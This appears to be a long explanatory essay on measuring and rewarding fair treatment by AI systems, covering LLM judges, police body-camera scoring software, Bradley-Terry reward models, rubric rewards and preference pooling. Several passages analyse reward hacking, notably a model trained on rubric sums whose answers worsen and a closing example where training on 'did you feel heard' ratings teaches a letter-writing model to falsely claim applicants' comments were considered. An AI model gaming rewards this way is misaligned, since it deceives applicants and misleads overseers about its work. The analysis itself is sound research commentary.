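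| Score | Average correlation between two people | Correlation between GPT-5 and the people's combined scores | Average gap between GPT-5 and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactional | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.35 points |
| Procedural | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.42 points |
| Distributive | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.37 points |

GPT-5 ranked the dialogues about as people did. The comparison slightly favors GPT-5, because combining three people's scores removes some of their individual quirks and makes the result easier to match. The gap of roughly 0.4 points matters for a single dialogue, but over many dialogues the errors will partly cancel out unless GPT-5 is consistently strict or lenient.

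A more specific worry is self-preference, a model's tendency to favour text from its own family, because GPT-5 wrote some of the replies, played the customer and judged the result. Ng and colleagues had four models score the same dialogues, put their scores on a common scale, and compared each judge with the average of the other three. All four favoured their own family most. The advantage was 0.09 standard deviations for GPT-5, 0.15 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.19 for Qwen3-32B and 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B.

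For GPT-5 that comes to perhaps 0.06 points on the five-point scale, too little to affect most of the ranking but about as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's lead over GPT-5. In this comparison all four judges, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, put GPT-5 slightly ahead. The two are best treated as tied.

Some judges also scored more generously than others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave GPT-5's replies an average of 3.64, while Qwen3-32B gave them 4.48. A rule such as "every system must score at least 4 for treatment" therefore needs to name the judge, and an office that changes its judge will have to score its old cases again.

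Changing the simulated customer also affected some agents' scores. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the customer, the overall scores of the two leading agents barely moved, but that of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 2.73 to 3.23. Experienced service workers rated the simulated customers' realism at 4.12 out of 5. But even a realistic simulated customer has no money at stake and no feelings to report afterwards, and the agreement in the table is between a model and three onlookers.

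### Scoring police video

Police software has gone through a similar check with real encounters. TrustStat, made by Polis Solutions, analyses facial expressions, tone of voice and wording in body camera footage, and scores neutrality, participation, respect and trust. *Multi-Modal Analysis of Body-Worn Camera Recordings* (Dolly, 2026) reports a validation study of TrustStat funded by the US National Institute of Justice. The National Policing Institute, the research organisation where Dolly works, ran the evaluation, but Polis's two founders and other staff are also listed as authors.

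The researchers chose ten videos from Dallas that ranged from low to high procedural justice and showed them to 30 community members, 23 academics and graduate students, and 13 police supervisors. Each person rated the officer on 18 items using a seven-point scale, so totals could run from 18 to 126. The median total was between 90.5 and 93.0 in each of the three groups, and 89.49 for TrustStat. The differences were not statistically significant, and the report concludes that the software's judgements were equivalent to people's.

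That conclusion is much stronger than the evidence supports. TrustStat's original scores ran from −0.02 to 0.26, and the researchers stretched them to fit the range of the human scores before comparing them, so some of the similarity comes from the rescaling. Medians can also match when the software and people rank the videos in opposite order. If people give three videos 80, 90 and 100 and the software gives them 100, 90 and 80, both medians are 90. Comparing the rankings would be a better test, but the report's only evidence on this is a chart of average scores, which are close for most videos. Finding no significant difference is also weak evidence of equivalence when there are only ten software scores to compare.

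The gaps between TrustStat's scores and people's scores were widest for two videos of people in apparent mental distress who said little or nothing to the officers. For participation, scored from 3 to 21, TrustStat gave one of these videos 17.2, while the three groups of people gave it averages of 11.3 to 11.5. Dolly suggests that the software may be more sensitive than people to cues of involvement, or that people discount those cues because of tone and context.

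A simpler explanation is that the language part of the software scores only the officer's words. Its markers for participation include greetings, acknowledgements and the number of questions asked. An officer who asks many questions of someone too distressed to answer could get a high score, even though the person hardly participated. Counting GPT-5's questions about the hotel booking has the same flaw.

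The researchers also excluded many of the encounters where a score would matter most, including traffic stops, violent or noisy scenes, and encounters with people who have heavy accents. The coders were volunteers from one area. Most importantly, as Dolly acknowledges, nobody asked the people in the videos how the officers had treated them, and an encounter that looks fair to a coder may have been offensive to the person in it.

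The similarity between the three groups of coders may not hold elsewhere either. Darwin (2026), in *Research Brief*, describes a study by Tansill and Tankebe of 140 recorded stop-and-search encounters in England, which police supervisors and members of the public judged differently. Software can't match both groups when they disagree, so somebody has to decide whose judgement it should predict.

#### A second test in Virginia Beach

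McLean, Rojek and Nix tested TrustStat independently in *Artificial intelligence in police research*. They used footage from a randomised trial of de-escalation training that McLean, Bussey and colleagues (2026) had already evaluated with human coders in *Police de-escalation training and its effects on communication*. Polis had designed both the training and the software, but the software had no information about which officers had taken the course.

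Officers who the coders said repeated commands got lower scores from TrustStat for respect (a correlation of −0.38), calm (−0.35) and tone (−0.37). Officers whom the coders found more empathetic got higher scores for respect and calm, but the correlations were weak, at 0.22, so empathy ratings would account for only about 5% of the variation in respect scores. TrustStat's clarity score rose when officers gave more commands and fell when coders noticed empathy, so a police force that included it in a total for good treatment would be rewarding officers for giving more commands.

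Both methods showed that the training improved communication, though on different measures. Human coders found that trained officers were more likely to try to start a personal conversation and less likely to repeat commands. TrustStat gave trained officers higher scores for respect, calm and tone.

A weak score can still detect a difference between two groups, because errors unrelated to the training tend to cancel out over hundreds of clips. It is a poor basis for judging one officer, whose score may come from a handful of clips. Dolly nonetheless proposes using such software to assess individual performance and flag troublesome behaviour. An officer would also find it hard to challenge a low score, because Polis declined to tell the researchers how it calculates the scores, citing trade secrets. That secrecy fits poorly with the procedural justice the software is meant to score. McLean,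 Rojek and Nix recommend such tools only for a first pass, to find patterns that people should then examine.

### Fairness ratings between AI agents

In ServiceBench, one AI system plays a customer so that researchers can learn how another might treat real customers. *Interactional Fairness in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Binkyte, 2025) scores how AI agents treat each other when no human is involved. It adapts Colquitt's questions about respect and explanation, so that one agent rates from 1 to 5 how polite the other's message was or how clear its reasons were.

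In the experiment, one GPT-4 agent proposed how to divide ten tokens and another rated the proposal and accepted or rejected it. Binkyte varied the tone (respectful or dismissive), the reasons given (clear or vague), the agents' relationship (collaborating or competing) and the split (5–5, 6–4 or 7–3). She ran each of the 24 combinations five times, for a total of 120 negotiations.

The automated ratings mostly matched the treatment Binkyte had written into the proposals. Respectful proposals scored close to 5 for respect, and dismissive ones scored much lower. Rude proposals with good reasons still scored well for explanation, so the ratings distinguished respect from explanation. But explanations of the same quality scored lower when the split was less equal, so the outcome affected the rating of the process.

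The agents almost always rejected 7–3 splits and accepted 6–4 splits mainly when the proposal was both respectful and well explained. They sometimes rejected an equal split because of its tone. This resembles human behaviour, but the example prompt told the second agent to assess tone and justification and to decide based on perceived fairness. The agent may only have been following instructions when it rejected an offer of five tokens because it was rude.

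Binkyte assumes that these agents feel nothing, and treats fairness as a property of their behaviour, meaning whether a message follows social norms that people would recognise. On that assumption, a respect rating of 2 describes the text and can't mean that anybody was wronged. The rating may still be useful if the same agents will later write to people, or if rude messages make other agents reject good proposals and delay the work.

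Automatic scoring lacks the firsthand reports that gave Colquitt's questionnaire its authority. When an employee answers that her manager was disrespectful, she is reporting something that happened to her, and a researcher who disagrees has to take her answer seriously. Nobody can give such a report about an exchange between two agents. If a rating seems wrong, researchers can check it only by asking people how they would take the same message, or by comparing the rating with a fault they planted. The remedy for a low rating also differs. A manager who insults employees should stop, but if an agent turns down fair offers because of their tone, the developer could just as well train it to ignore tone, and no one would be worse off.

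### Tests a treatment score should pass

Questionnaire developers check what a score measures by comparing it with other measures. A good respect score should agree with other measures of respect (convergent validity) and agree less with measures of different things, such as accuracy or writing skill (discriminant validity).

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 AI benchmarks by running 53 models on each and checking which benchmarks ranked the models similarly. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often agreed only weakly. Reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with each other. None of the 56 tested how an AI system treats a person it is making a decision about, but two of the findings are a warning for anyone who wants to test this.

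BBQ is a popular test of social bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased, or because it reasons poorly. Across models, accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. A test of respectful treatment could likewise measure general ability, because more capable models write better letters of every kind.

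Desai and colleagues separated benchmarks scored by an LLM judge from all the others and found that sharing a scoring method predicted similar rankings, while sharing a concept did not. Suppose an office has an LLM judge score 200 letters for respect and for giving reasons. The two scores correlate at 0.8, but the respect score correlates at only 0.3 with what applicants say about respect. Both scores then probably reflect the judge's general impression of each letter. Agreement from a second LLM judge wouldn't help much, since both judges might have the same biases. The office needs to compare the scores with another kind of evidence, such as surveys or logs.

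#### Agreement with decision subjects

The most important comparison is between the judge's scores and the views of the people whose cases the office decided. ServiceBench and the two TrustStat studies don't include it. An office could survey a random sample of applicants, have the judge score their letters without seeing the survey answers, and compare the scores with the answers separately for people who won and people who lost.

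Even an excellent judge won't agree perfectly with applicants' ratings, because applicants may answer somewhat differently on another day, and no judge can predict that noise. If the ratings have a reliability of 0.8, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of 0.8, or about 0.89. A judge that agreed with applicants perfectly would still measure only their experience, not whether anyone considered their comments.

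#### Separation from outcome and fluency

An evaluator can test whether the outcome affects the score by changing only the final decision in a hearing transcript from refused to granted. The score for respect during the hearing should stay the same. If it rises by half a point, the automated judge is partly scoring the outcome, as Binkyte's rater did.

Fluency needs a similar test. The evaluator could rewrite letter B, the refusal with full reasons, in clumsy but accurate English, and polish letter A, which offered sympathy but no reasons. Letter B should still get the higher score for giving reasons.

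Length is a related problem, because raters may mistake a long reply for a thorough one. Ng and colleagues compared ServiceBench dialogues about the same complaint, adjusting for the agent, and found that those in which the agent wrote more got lower scores, especially for interactional justice. They take this as evidence that the judge doesn't reward verbosity. But conversations that go badly tend to run longer, which would produce the same pattern even if the judge scored long replies slightly higher. A cleaner test would be to add a paragraph of filler to a finished reply and score it again.

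#### Sensitivity to planted disrespect

The last kind of test is to add a known fault to an otherwise unchanged letter and see whether the right score falls. Binkyte's experiment did this for tone and explanation, but the faults were blatant. One dismissive proposal announced that the agent was taking seven tokens and would allow no debate. The disrespect that applicants complain about is often quieter, so a test for a benefit office should include several grades of it:

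- an open insult, such as calling the applicant lazy
- an accusation without grounds, such as a hint that she invented her sister
- a condescending phrase, such as "as we would have thought was obvious"
- silence about the one question she asked

The evaluator should also make harmless changes, such as a different date, to see how often the score falls for no reason. Suppose a judge marks down 95 of 100 letters with an insult, 20 with an unfounded hint, and 15 with a new date. That judge can detect insults but barely detects unfounded hints, since it marks them down only slightly more often than a harmless change.

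Sham voice may leave no trace in the letter, so a planted phrase cannot test for it. An evaluator still needs the system's log or a counterfactual test.

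## Putting process scores into a reward

A benefit office could use treatment scores only to monitor its letters, or it could also use them as a reward to train the model that writes the letters. Mistakes in the scores do more damage in training, because the model learns to do whatever the scores mistakenly reward.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, using a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe the assumption behind it. Each rater privately assigns a reward, r, to each response, and the larger the gap between two responses, the more reliably the rater picks the better one:

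P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

With no gap, raters pick A half the time. A gap of 1 raises that to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%.

Nobody can observe these private rewards. Developers therefore adjust the reward model until its scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising this loss over all the pairs:

loss = −Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

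A pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the model scores the preferred letter 2 points higher than the other letter, and 2.13 if it scores the preferred letter 2 points lower.

Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 10 to the score of every letter about the same application would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 4 has no meaning by itself. An office can use such a reward model to rank two letters for respect, but not to judge whether either is respectful enough.

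The developers then train a second model to produce text that scores well. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, give the usual objective, which in words is:

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The constant β controls how far the second model may drift from its original behaviour in search of a higher score.

### Separating treatment from outcome

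A rater who picks the better of two letters doesn't reveal whether the decision or the treatment made the difference. Suppose the reward is a simple sum:

r = a × outcome + b × treatment

Outcome is 1 if the letter announces the correct decision and 0 if it doesn't. Treatment is 1 if the letter is respectful and gives reasons, and 0 if it is curt. Suppose every training pair sets a correct, respectful letter against a wrong, curt one, which could easily happen if the office compares a strong model with a weak one. If raters pick the correct, respectful letter 88% of the time, the weights on outcome (a) and treatment (b) must add up to 2, but any split of the 2 between them fits the data equally well.

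| a | b | Correct and respectful beats wrong and curt | Correct and respectful beats correct and curt | Wrong and respectful beats correct and curt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

All three reward models fit the training data equally well, and a million more pairs of the same kind wouldn't help to choose between them. But the model in the top row gives no weight to how people are treated, and the one in the bottom row would train a system to favor courteous wrong answers over blunt correct ones.

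The office can solve this by adding pairs in which both letters announce the same decision. If raters pick the respectful letter in 73% of those pairs, b is 1, so a is also 1. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use the term "latent positivity" for the general requirement that every combination of the features that matter must have some chance of appearing in the data. When two features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, a developer can separate them in principle but needs a lot of data. If only 50 of 1,000 pairs have the same decision in both letters, the estimate of b depends on those 50, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6.

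The simple sum may also be wrong. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that the value of a feature usually depends on the task. For example, a summary should be more concise than a story. The value of respectful treatment probably depends on the outcome in a similar way, since a fair process matters most to people who are refused. Suppose a respectful letter is worth 1.5 after a refusal and 0.3 after a grant. A reward model trained only on grants would give treatment little weight, so the office needs matched pairs for both refusals and grants.

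The way letters are assigned to raters can also introduce error. If applicants rate only letters about their own claims, applicants with complicated cases will get longer letters and may also want more detail than most people do. The reward model could then learn that everyone likes long letters. Assigning letters to raters at random prevents this.

Developers can also ask raters why they chose a response. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) splits the reward into a part that reflects the rater's stated reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the choice by itself. In one version, the remainder must be about equal for both responses. This should help if a rater writes "it answered her question" and the preferred letter was also longer. But people don't always know what drove their choice, and in the American experiment on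 pretrial release, participants' stated priorities differed from their choices.

### Weights and minimum standards

Developers can combine outcome and treatment in at least four ways.

| Design | What determines the importance of treatment | Can a good outcome make up for humiliating someone? |
|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | The mix of pairs and raters | Yes |
| Separate scores with weights | The developer's choice of weights | Yes, if the outcome score is high enough |
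| Minimum standard | The developer's choice of threshold | No |
| Rubric items used as rewards | The list of items and the rule for combining them | Depends on the rule |

Separate scores make the weight on treatment visible, but somebody still has to choose it. The effects from the hiring experiment don't supply this weight, because they average over many people and don't measure how much of one value is worth giving up for another. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, gives each dimension of behaviour a fixed weight from 0 to 3 and chooses the weights by testing which ones work best for each type of task. That requires an independent measure of what "best" means, which a benefit office doesn't have for trading dignity against correct payments.

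ServiceBench takes a plain average, which weights the scores equally, and that is also a choice. An agent that scores 1 for interactional justice, 3 for procedural justice and 5 for distributive justice gets the same average as one that scores 3 on all of them. Taking the lowest score instead would give them 1 and 3. A geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, would give about 2.5 and 3, which penalises the imbalance but still counts the first agent's high score for distributive justice.

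The flaw matters more in training than in evaluation. A benchmark that averages scores will misjudge some conversations, but training on the average will teach a model to raise whichever score is easiest to raise. For example, the model will learn to offer money if that is easier than finding out what went wrong.

A minimum standard rules out this trade. *CARE* (2026) uses what it calls a veto reward:

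reward = ordinary reward × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Each s is 1 if the response satisfies a hard constraint and 0 if it doesn't, so a single violation reduces the whole reward to zero. In *CARE*, the constraints stop models from gaming the ordinary reward, but an office could use the same formula to forbid mockery or unfounded accusations. *RUBAS* has a weaker version, in which breaking a strict criterion lowers only the score for its dimension, so good scores on other dimensions can make up for it.

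Vetoes require a reliable judge. If a reward has eight vetoes and the judge wrongly finds a violation of each in 5% of good letters, only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of good letters will keep their reward, assuming the errors are independent. The office should therefore reserve vetoes for a few serious faults that the judge detects well. Earlier tests with planted faults would show which faults it detects well.

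A veto can also leave a model with nothing to learn from. Many of these projects use a training method called GRPO, which generates several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every response breaks a hard constraint, they all score zero and none is above average. The office could first train the model on examples of acceptable letters, so that at least some of its attempts pass. It would also need an ordinary score for letters that pass, since a veto gives no credit for treating people better than the minimum requires.

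For letters, the office can avoid much of the conflict between outcome and treatment by deciding the case first and training a model only to communicate the decision. Every letter the model writes about a case then has the same outcome, so a letter can't make up for rudeness by offering a better remedy. This doesn't work for voice, because a model that starts with a fixed decision can answer an applicant's argument but can't let it affect the decision.

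### Rubric items as rewards

Rubrics can supply the reward directly, without preference pairs. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 yes-or-no criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer. An LLM judge then checked each response against them. In one version, the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met:

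reward = Σ (weight × met) / Σ weight

Each criterion was scored 1 if met and 0 if not. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a listed pitfall 0.9. In another version, the judge read the whole list of criteria and gave a single grade from 1 to 10.

The single-grade version did best overall. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it scored up to a relative 31% higher than training on a judge's grade without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than criteria written for each question. The same is probably true of criteria for how applicants are treated. "The letter is respectful" would fit every case, whereas a letter could meet "the letter explains why the sister's 3,000 counts as the applicant's money" only by addressing this applicant's argument. Criteria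 written from reference answers also worked better than those written without them, so an office would do well to base its criteria on letters by its best caseworkers.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research that used checkable answers for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended ones, and found that the combination outperformed either method alone. Benefit decisions involve both kinds of problem. Software can check a refusal against the rules, and a grader can use a rubric to score the letter that explains it.

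Adding up rubric scores lets a response make up for missing a hard item by satisfying easy ones. Suppose a rubric for a letter gives a weight of 1.0 to answering the applicant's argument, which is essential, and 0.3 to each of four optional items: thanking her, wishing her well, giving a phone number and linking to general advice. The weights total 2.2. A letter that only answers the argument scores 1.0 / 2.2, or 0.45. A letter that includes only the four optional items scores 1.2 / 2.2, or 0.55, so training would favour it.

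*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on a weighted sum of rubric items. Its score on detailed criteria like those used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by physicians and not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters. It failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in text.

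The answers had become four times as long, but length wasn't the main cause of the drop in the physicians'-criteria score, since cutting the answers by 42% left the score about the same. Grouping the same items and giving credit only if every item in a group was met recovered about a third of the loss.

Their full method, ProRubric, adds a failure clause to each group, so that a failure such as delaying urgent care cancels the group's credit. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria and 35.0 on the detailed ones, beating the weighted sum on both, but the untrained model still did much better on the physicians' criteria. An LLM judge applied both sets of criteria, so the results don't show how clinicians would have rated the answers.

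Grouping works because it reduces the reward for meeting an isolated item. Suppose a model meets two of a group's three items with independent probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. Learning to meet the third then earns only 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%, of the group's weight on average. The model gains much more from completing a group that it already nearly satisfies.

An office could group three items from the earlier rubric for refusal letters: restating the applicant's argument, explaining why it failed, and giving the rule and facts behind the decision. A letter that quotes the savings limit but ignores the applicant's sister would then get no credit for any of the three.

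Adding up rubric items does damage in some domains but not all. Two LLM judges given no rubric preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained models' answers in writing and dialogue, but not in medicine. A refusal letter seems closer to the medical case, because it has to get a few things right and extra material can hide that they are missing.

### Training an agent to handle complaints

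Ng and colleagues tested whether training could improve the treatment scores in ServiceBench. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, in two steps on scenarios separate from the test.

The first step was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. The researchers took conversations from the seven agents in their main experiment and kept only those that scored at least 3 out of 5 on every kind of justice. A conversation with scores of 1, 3 and 5 would not qualify, even though its average is 3. After screening the agents' replies by hand, the researchers had 5,125 examples.

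The second step was direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley-Terry model to preference pairs without building a separate reward model. The fine-tuned model wrote five possible replies at selected points in a conversation. The researchers chose 1,018 pairs by hand to target weaknesses they had found earlier, such as offering money too soon.

| Qwen3-8B | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive | Overall | Customers who accepted | Average goodwill |
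|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.85 | 2.76 | 3.23 | 2.95 | 78.6% | $86 |
| After fine-tuning | 3.39 | 3.34 | 3.68 | 3.47 | 90.7% | $51 |
| After fine-tuning and DPO | 3.69 | 3.46 | 3.60 | 3.58 | 95.8% | $45 |

On the same test, GPT-5 scored 3.44 overall and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 3.47, so a much smaller model caught up with them by training on this one task. After training, the smaller model also offered about half as much goodwill as before.

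Preference training raised the interactional score by 0.30, while the distributive score fell by 0.08. The overall average rose, which hides the drop. When Ng and colleagues ran three other agents five times each on 100 scenarios, distributive scores had a standard deviation of 0.07 or 0.08 between runs, so the drop could easily be chance. Interactional scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03 to 0.06, so the interactional gain is much harder to attribute to chance.

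These results show that training can change how an agent treats people, at least as GPT-5 judges it. People chose the preference pairs, so the model was not optimized against GPT-5's scores. The results therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if those scores were the reward, which could encourage sycophancy. No real customers rated the trained agent.

### Scoring the reasoning behind a decision

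*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) presents the Fairness Reward Model, which scores each step of a language model's written reasoning for whether it relies on stereotypes. This is narrower than rewarding fair treatment, which the name may suggest.

To build it, the researchers had four Llama models reason through 4,395 questions from BBQ, the social bias test, which produced 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of these steps as biased, and the researchers trained a small model to predict the labels. Three of the researchers also labelled samples of 100 steps. They agreed with each other 88% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini's labels 75% of the time.

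The reward model then helps to make decisions as follows:

1. A language model reasons through the same case 32 times and reaches an answer each time.
2. The Fairness Reward Model scores every step from 0 to 1 and averages the scores for each attempt.
3. Each attempt gets a vote weighted by e^(score / τ), where a smaller τ gives fairness more influence.
4. The answer with the largest total weight wins.

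In one published example about a defendant's risk of reoffending, an attempt that treated race as neutral and rated the risk low scored 0.931. Another, which cited the defendant's race as a risk factor and rated the risk high, scored 0.699. With τ at 0.2, the usual setting, the first attempt gets about 3.2 times as much weight as the second. If 8 attempts resembled the first and 24 the second, a simple majority vote would label the defendant high-risk, but the weighted vote would narrowly favor low risk.

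Hall and colleagues tried the method on three tasks:

| Task | Groups compared | Reduction in unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether defendants will reoffend | African American and white defendants | Gap in false positives fell by 25–75% |
| Flagging toxic comments | Comments mentioning different religions or sexual orientations | Gaps fell by up to 40% |
| Identifying occupations from biographies | Women and men | Gap fell by more than 20% |

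Accuracy did not fall significantly in these tests, and it rose by about four percentage points for toxic comments. The method also mostly worked with reasoning from Mistral, a model whose output the researchers hadn't used in training, although one measure of racial unfairness was worse than under a simple majority vote.

The method's scores can still miss a stereotype's influence on the answer, because every step counts equally. One attempt that mentioned a racial stereotype and then set it aside scored 0.7443, while another that used it to reach a high-risk label scored 0.7450. Hall and colleagues also note that a model's written reasoning often doesn't match what produced its answer.

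Of the process values, the method addresses part of neutrality. It doesn't check whether the defendant could speak, whether anyone considered what he said, or how he learned of the decision. It also leaves the underlying model unchanged, since it only reweights votes after the model has finished reasoning. Hall and colleagues suggest that future work could use the scores in training.

### When groups disagree about respect

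People can want opposite things from the same letter, just as raters from different backgrounds scored the Los Angeles traffic stops differently. Suppose 70% of applicants like letters that use their first name, and 30% find this disrespectful and want a title and surname. Within each group, people pick the form of address they like 88% of the time. In a pooled dataset, the first-name letter wins this often:

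0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.65

The Bradley-Terry model converts the 65% preference for first names into a lead of about 0.6. No applicant has that preference, since each applicant's real gap is 2 in one direction or the other. A system that always sends the higher-scoring letter will use first names for everyone, so the minority will always get the form of address they find disrespectful.

The pooled choices don't show that a minority exists. The same 65% would result if all applicants mildly preferred first names, in which case using them would offend hardly anyone. If the groups were equal in size, the result would be 50%, and the reward model would learn to score the forms of address equally, even though everybody cares which one is used.

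*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* shows this in a simulation of two groups with opposite preferences about five features. The pooled model gave almost no weight to any feature. It predicted the overall choices well, but its errors in predicting each group's choices were roughly eight times as large.

Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) call this a failure of procedural fairness, meaning that training ignores some people's preferences. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, listed for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, they simulated 60 raters in three groups, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. They compared one pooled reward model with three separate ones, each trained on a cluster of similar raters.

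| Group | Accuracy of the pooled model | Accuracy of the separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Best served by the pooled model | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| Second group | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Third group | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups shrank from 15.9 points to 9.6, and the group that had done best under pooling then did worst. But this is weak evidence about majorities, because the researchers call one group the majority even though all three groups had 20 members. The pooled model was also right less than half the time, which is worse than guessing, so a better pooled model might have left less room for improvement. And the simulated raters disagreed about length and style, not about respect.

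Pooling may also do less harm to average satisfaction than some earlier research suggested. According to *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, the most extreme losses arise when raters compare responses that differ from those the model produces at the start of training. An office could reduce this problem by asking raters to compare letters from its own model. But average satisfaction can be high even when a minority is served badly, as the first-name example shows.

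How to handle disagreement depends on what the ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters, who may extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, provide evidence, or exercise authority on behalf of the public. Coyne recommends splitting ratings into separate dimensions and choosing the right role for each.

If raters disagree about whether a letter gives a reason, their ratings are evidence about a fact, and the office can reasonably go with the majority. If they disagree about whether a phrase is insulting, the office needs to know what share of them are insulted, so it shouldn't reduce the ratings to a yes or no. Whether the office should use first names is closer to a policy choice. Raters could have some authority over that if they represent the people affected and the office agrees to be bound by their decision, but an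 ordinary pool of paid annotators meets neither condition.

The office could also apply a minimum standard across groups. Suppose the majority rates first-name letters 5 out of 5 and the minority rates them 2, while both groups rate "Dear Maria Santos" 4. First-name letters have the higher average, 4.1 to 4.0. If the office instead chooses the letter whose lowest group rating is highest, it will use the full name, which lowers the majority's rating by only one point. For something as simple as a form of address, the office could just ask each applicant.

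### Bias against dialects

Reward models can also treat groups differently because of how people write. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models' accuracy in matching human preferences was 4% lower on average for the African American Language texts. They often gave these texts lower scores, and favoured replies in White Mainstream English even when the user had written in African American Language.

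Many applicants who speak African American Language may expect an official letter to use mainstream English. A reward model that gives their dialect lower scores could still harm them, because quoting what an applicant wrote is one good way to show that she has been heard. The model might prefer a letter that paraphrases her, or one that leaves out her argument altogether.

Differences other than dialect also matter. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) audited reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, and found substantial differences in how well the models agreed with each group. Song and colleagues found that all eight reward models they tested scored research abstracts differently by academic discipline. The models may have scored some disciplines higher because their abstracts seemed better written, so this is weak evidence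 of how they would treat benefit applicants.

An office can check its reward model for dialect bias before using it in training. It could take letters that quote applicants, rewrite only the quotations in another dialect without changing the facts, and compare the scores. If the scores fall, giving treatment more weight would increase the bias's influence on the letters.

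## When a system learns to make people feel heard

An office that rewards its system for making applicants feel respected can get that result by respecting them or by seeming to. Applicants often can't tell the difference, because they don't see what happens to their comments.

### From rating to learned behaviour

Suppose the benefit office asks every applicant "Did you feel heard?" on a scale from 1 to 5 and uses the answers to train the model that writes its letters. Most applicants can judge only by the letter, so the reward model learns which features of a letter predict a high rating, such as a correct summary of the applicant's argument. After many rounds of training, the letters seem more attentive. The system that decides the cases has not changed, because the score never depended on it.

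So far, the reward is the same whether or not anyone considered the comments, but when the process fails, dishonest letters earn a higher reward. Suppose the system decides 20% of cases before the applicant's comments arrive. Applicants whose comments arrived in time rate their letters 4.0. The other applicants give 2.5 to a letter that admits the comments came too late, and 4.0 to one that falsely claims the office considered them. Honest letters average 0.8 × 4.0 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 3.7.

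The office could raise that average to 4.0 by waiting for everyone's comments or by lying in its letters. Both earn the same reward, but a model that only writes letters can't delay the decision, so training can only teach it to lie, even if nobody at the office intends this.

A good imitation would also be hard to spot, because it would look more like letter B, with its full reasons, than like letter A, with its stock sympathy.

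### Fair process as pacification

Critics of procedural justice research had a version of this worry long before language models. If people accept bad outcomes more readily after a respectful hearing, authorities can use such hearings to keep them quiet. MacCoun traces the argument to several writers. Cohen argued in 1985 that employers whose interests conflict with their workers' may offer limited participation to win their loyalty. In 1952 the sociologist Erving Goffman described how con artists "cool the mark out" by helping the victim accept the loss and go home quietly. He thought the complaint departments of shops did something similar.

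MacCoun adds two cases from his own research on civil disputes. In one, the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client might refuse it because she wanted her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and sat her in the witness chair. She told her story and then accepted the settlement. In the other, an insurance executive asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

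MacCoun describes a survey of 996 workers who had been fired or laid off. How workers felt their employer had treated them at the dismissal was a better predictor of whether they filed a claim than the amount they expected to win. The researchers estimated that employers could have saved $13,200 per dismissal if workers had seen their treatment as honest and respectful. Some of the avoided claims would have failed anyway, and dropping those spares both sides trouble, but when a claim would have succeeded, the employer keeps money it owed the worker.

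One objection to the critique is that it is condescending, because it implies that scholars know better than ordinary people whether a process treated those people well. Another is that feeling heard has some value in itself. Many people who lose should have lost, and it is usually healthy for people to come to terms with a loss they can't change. MacCoun takes both points seriously but thinks researchers can study the problem without deciding what a just outcome would be, by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it works.

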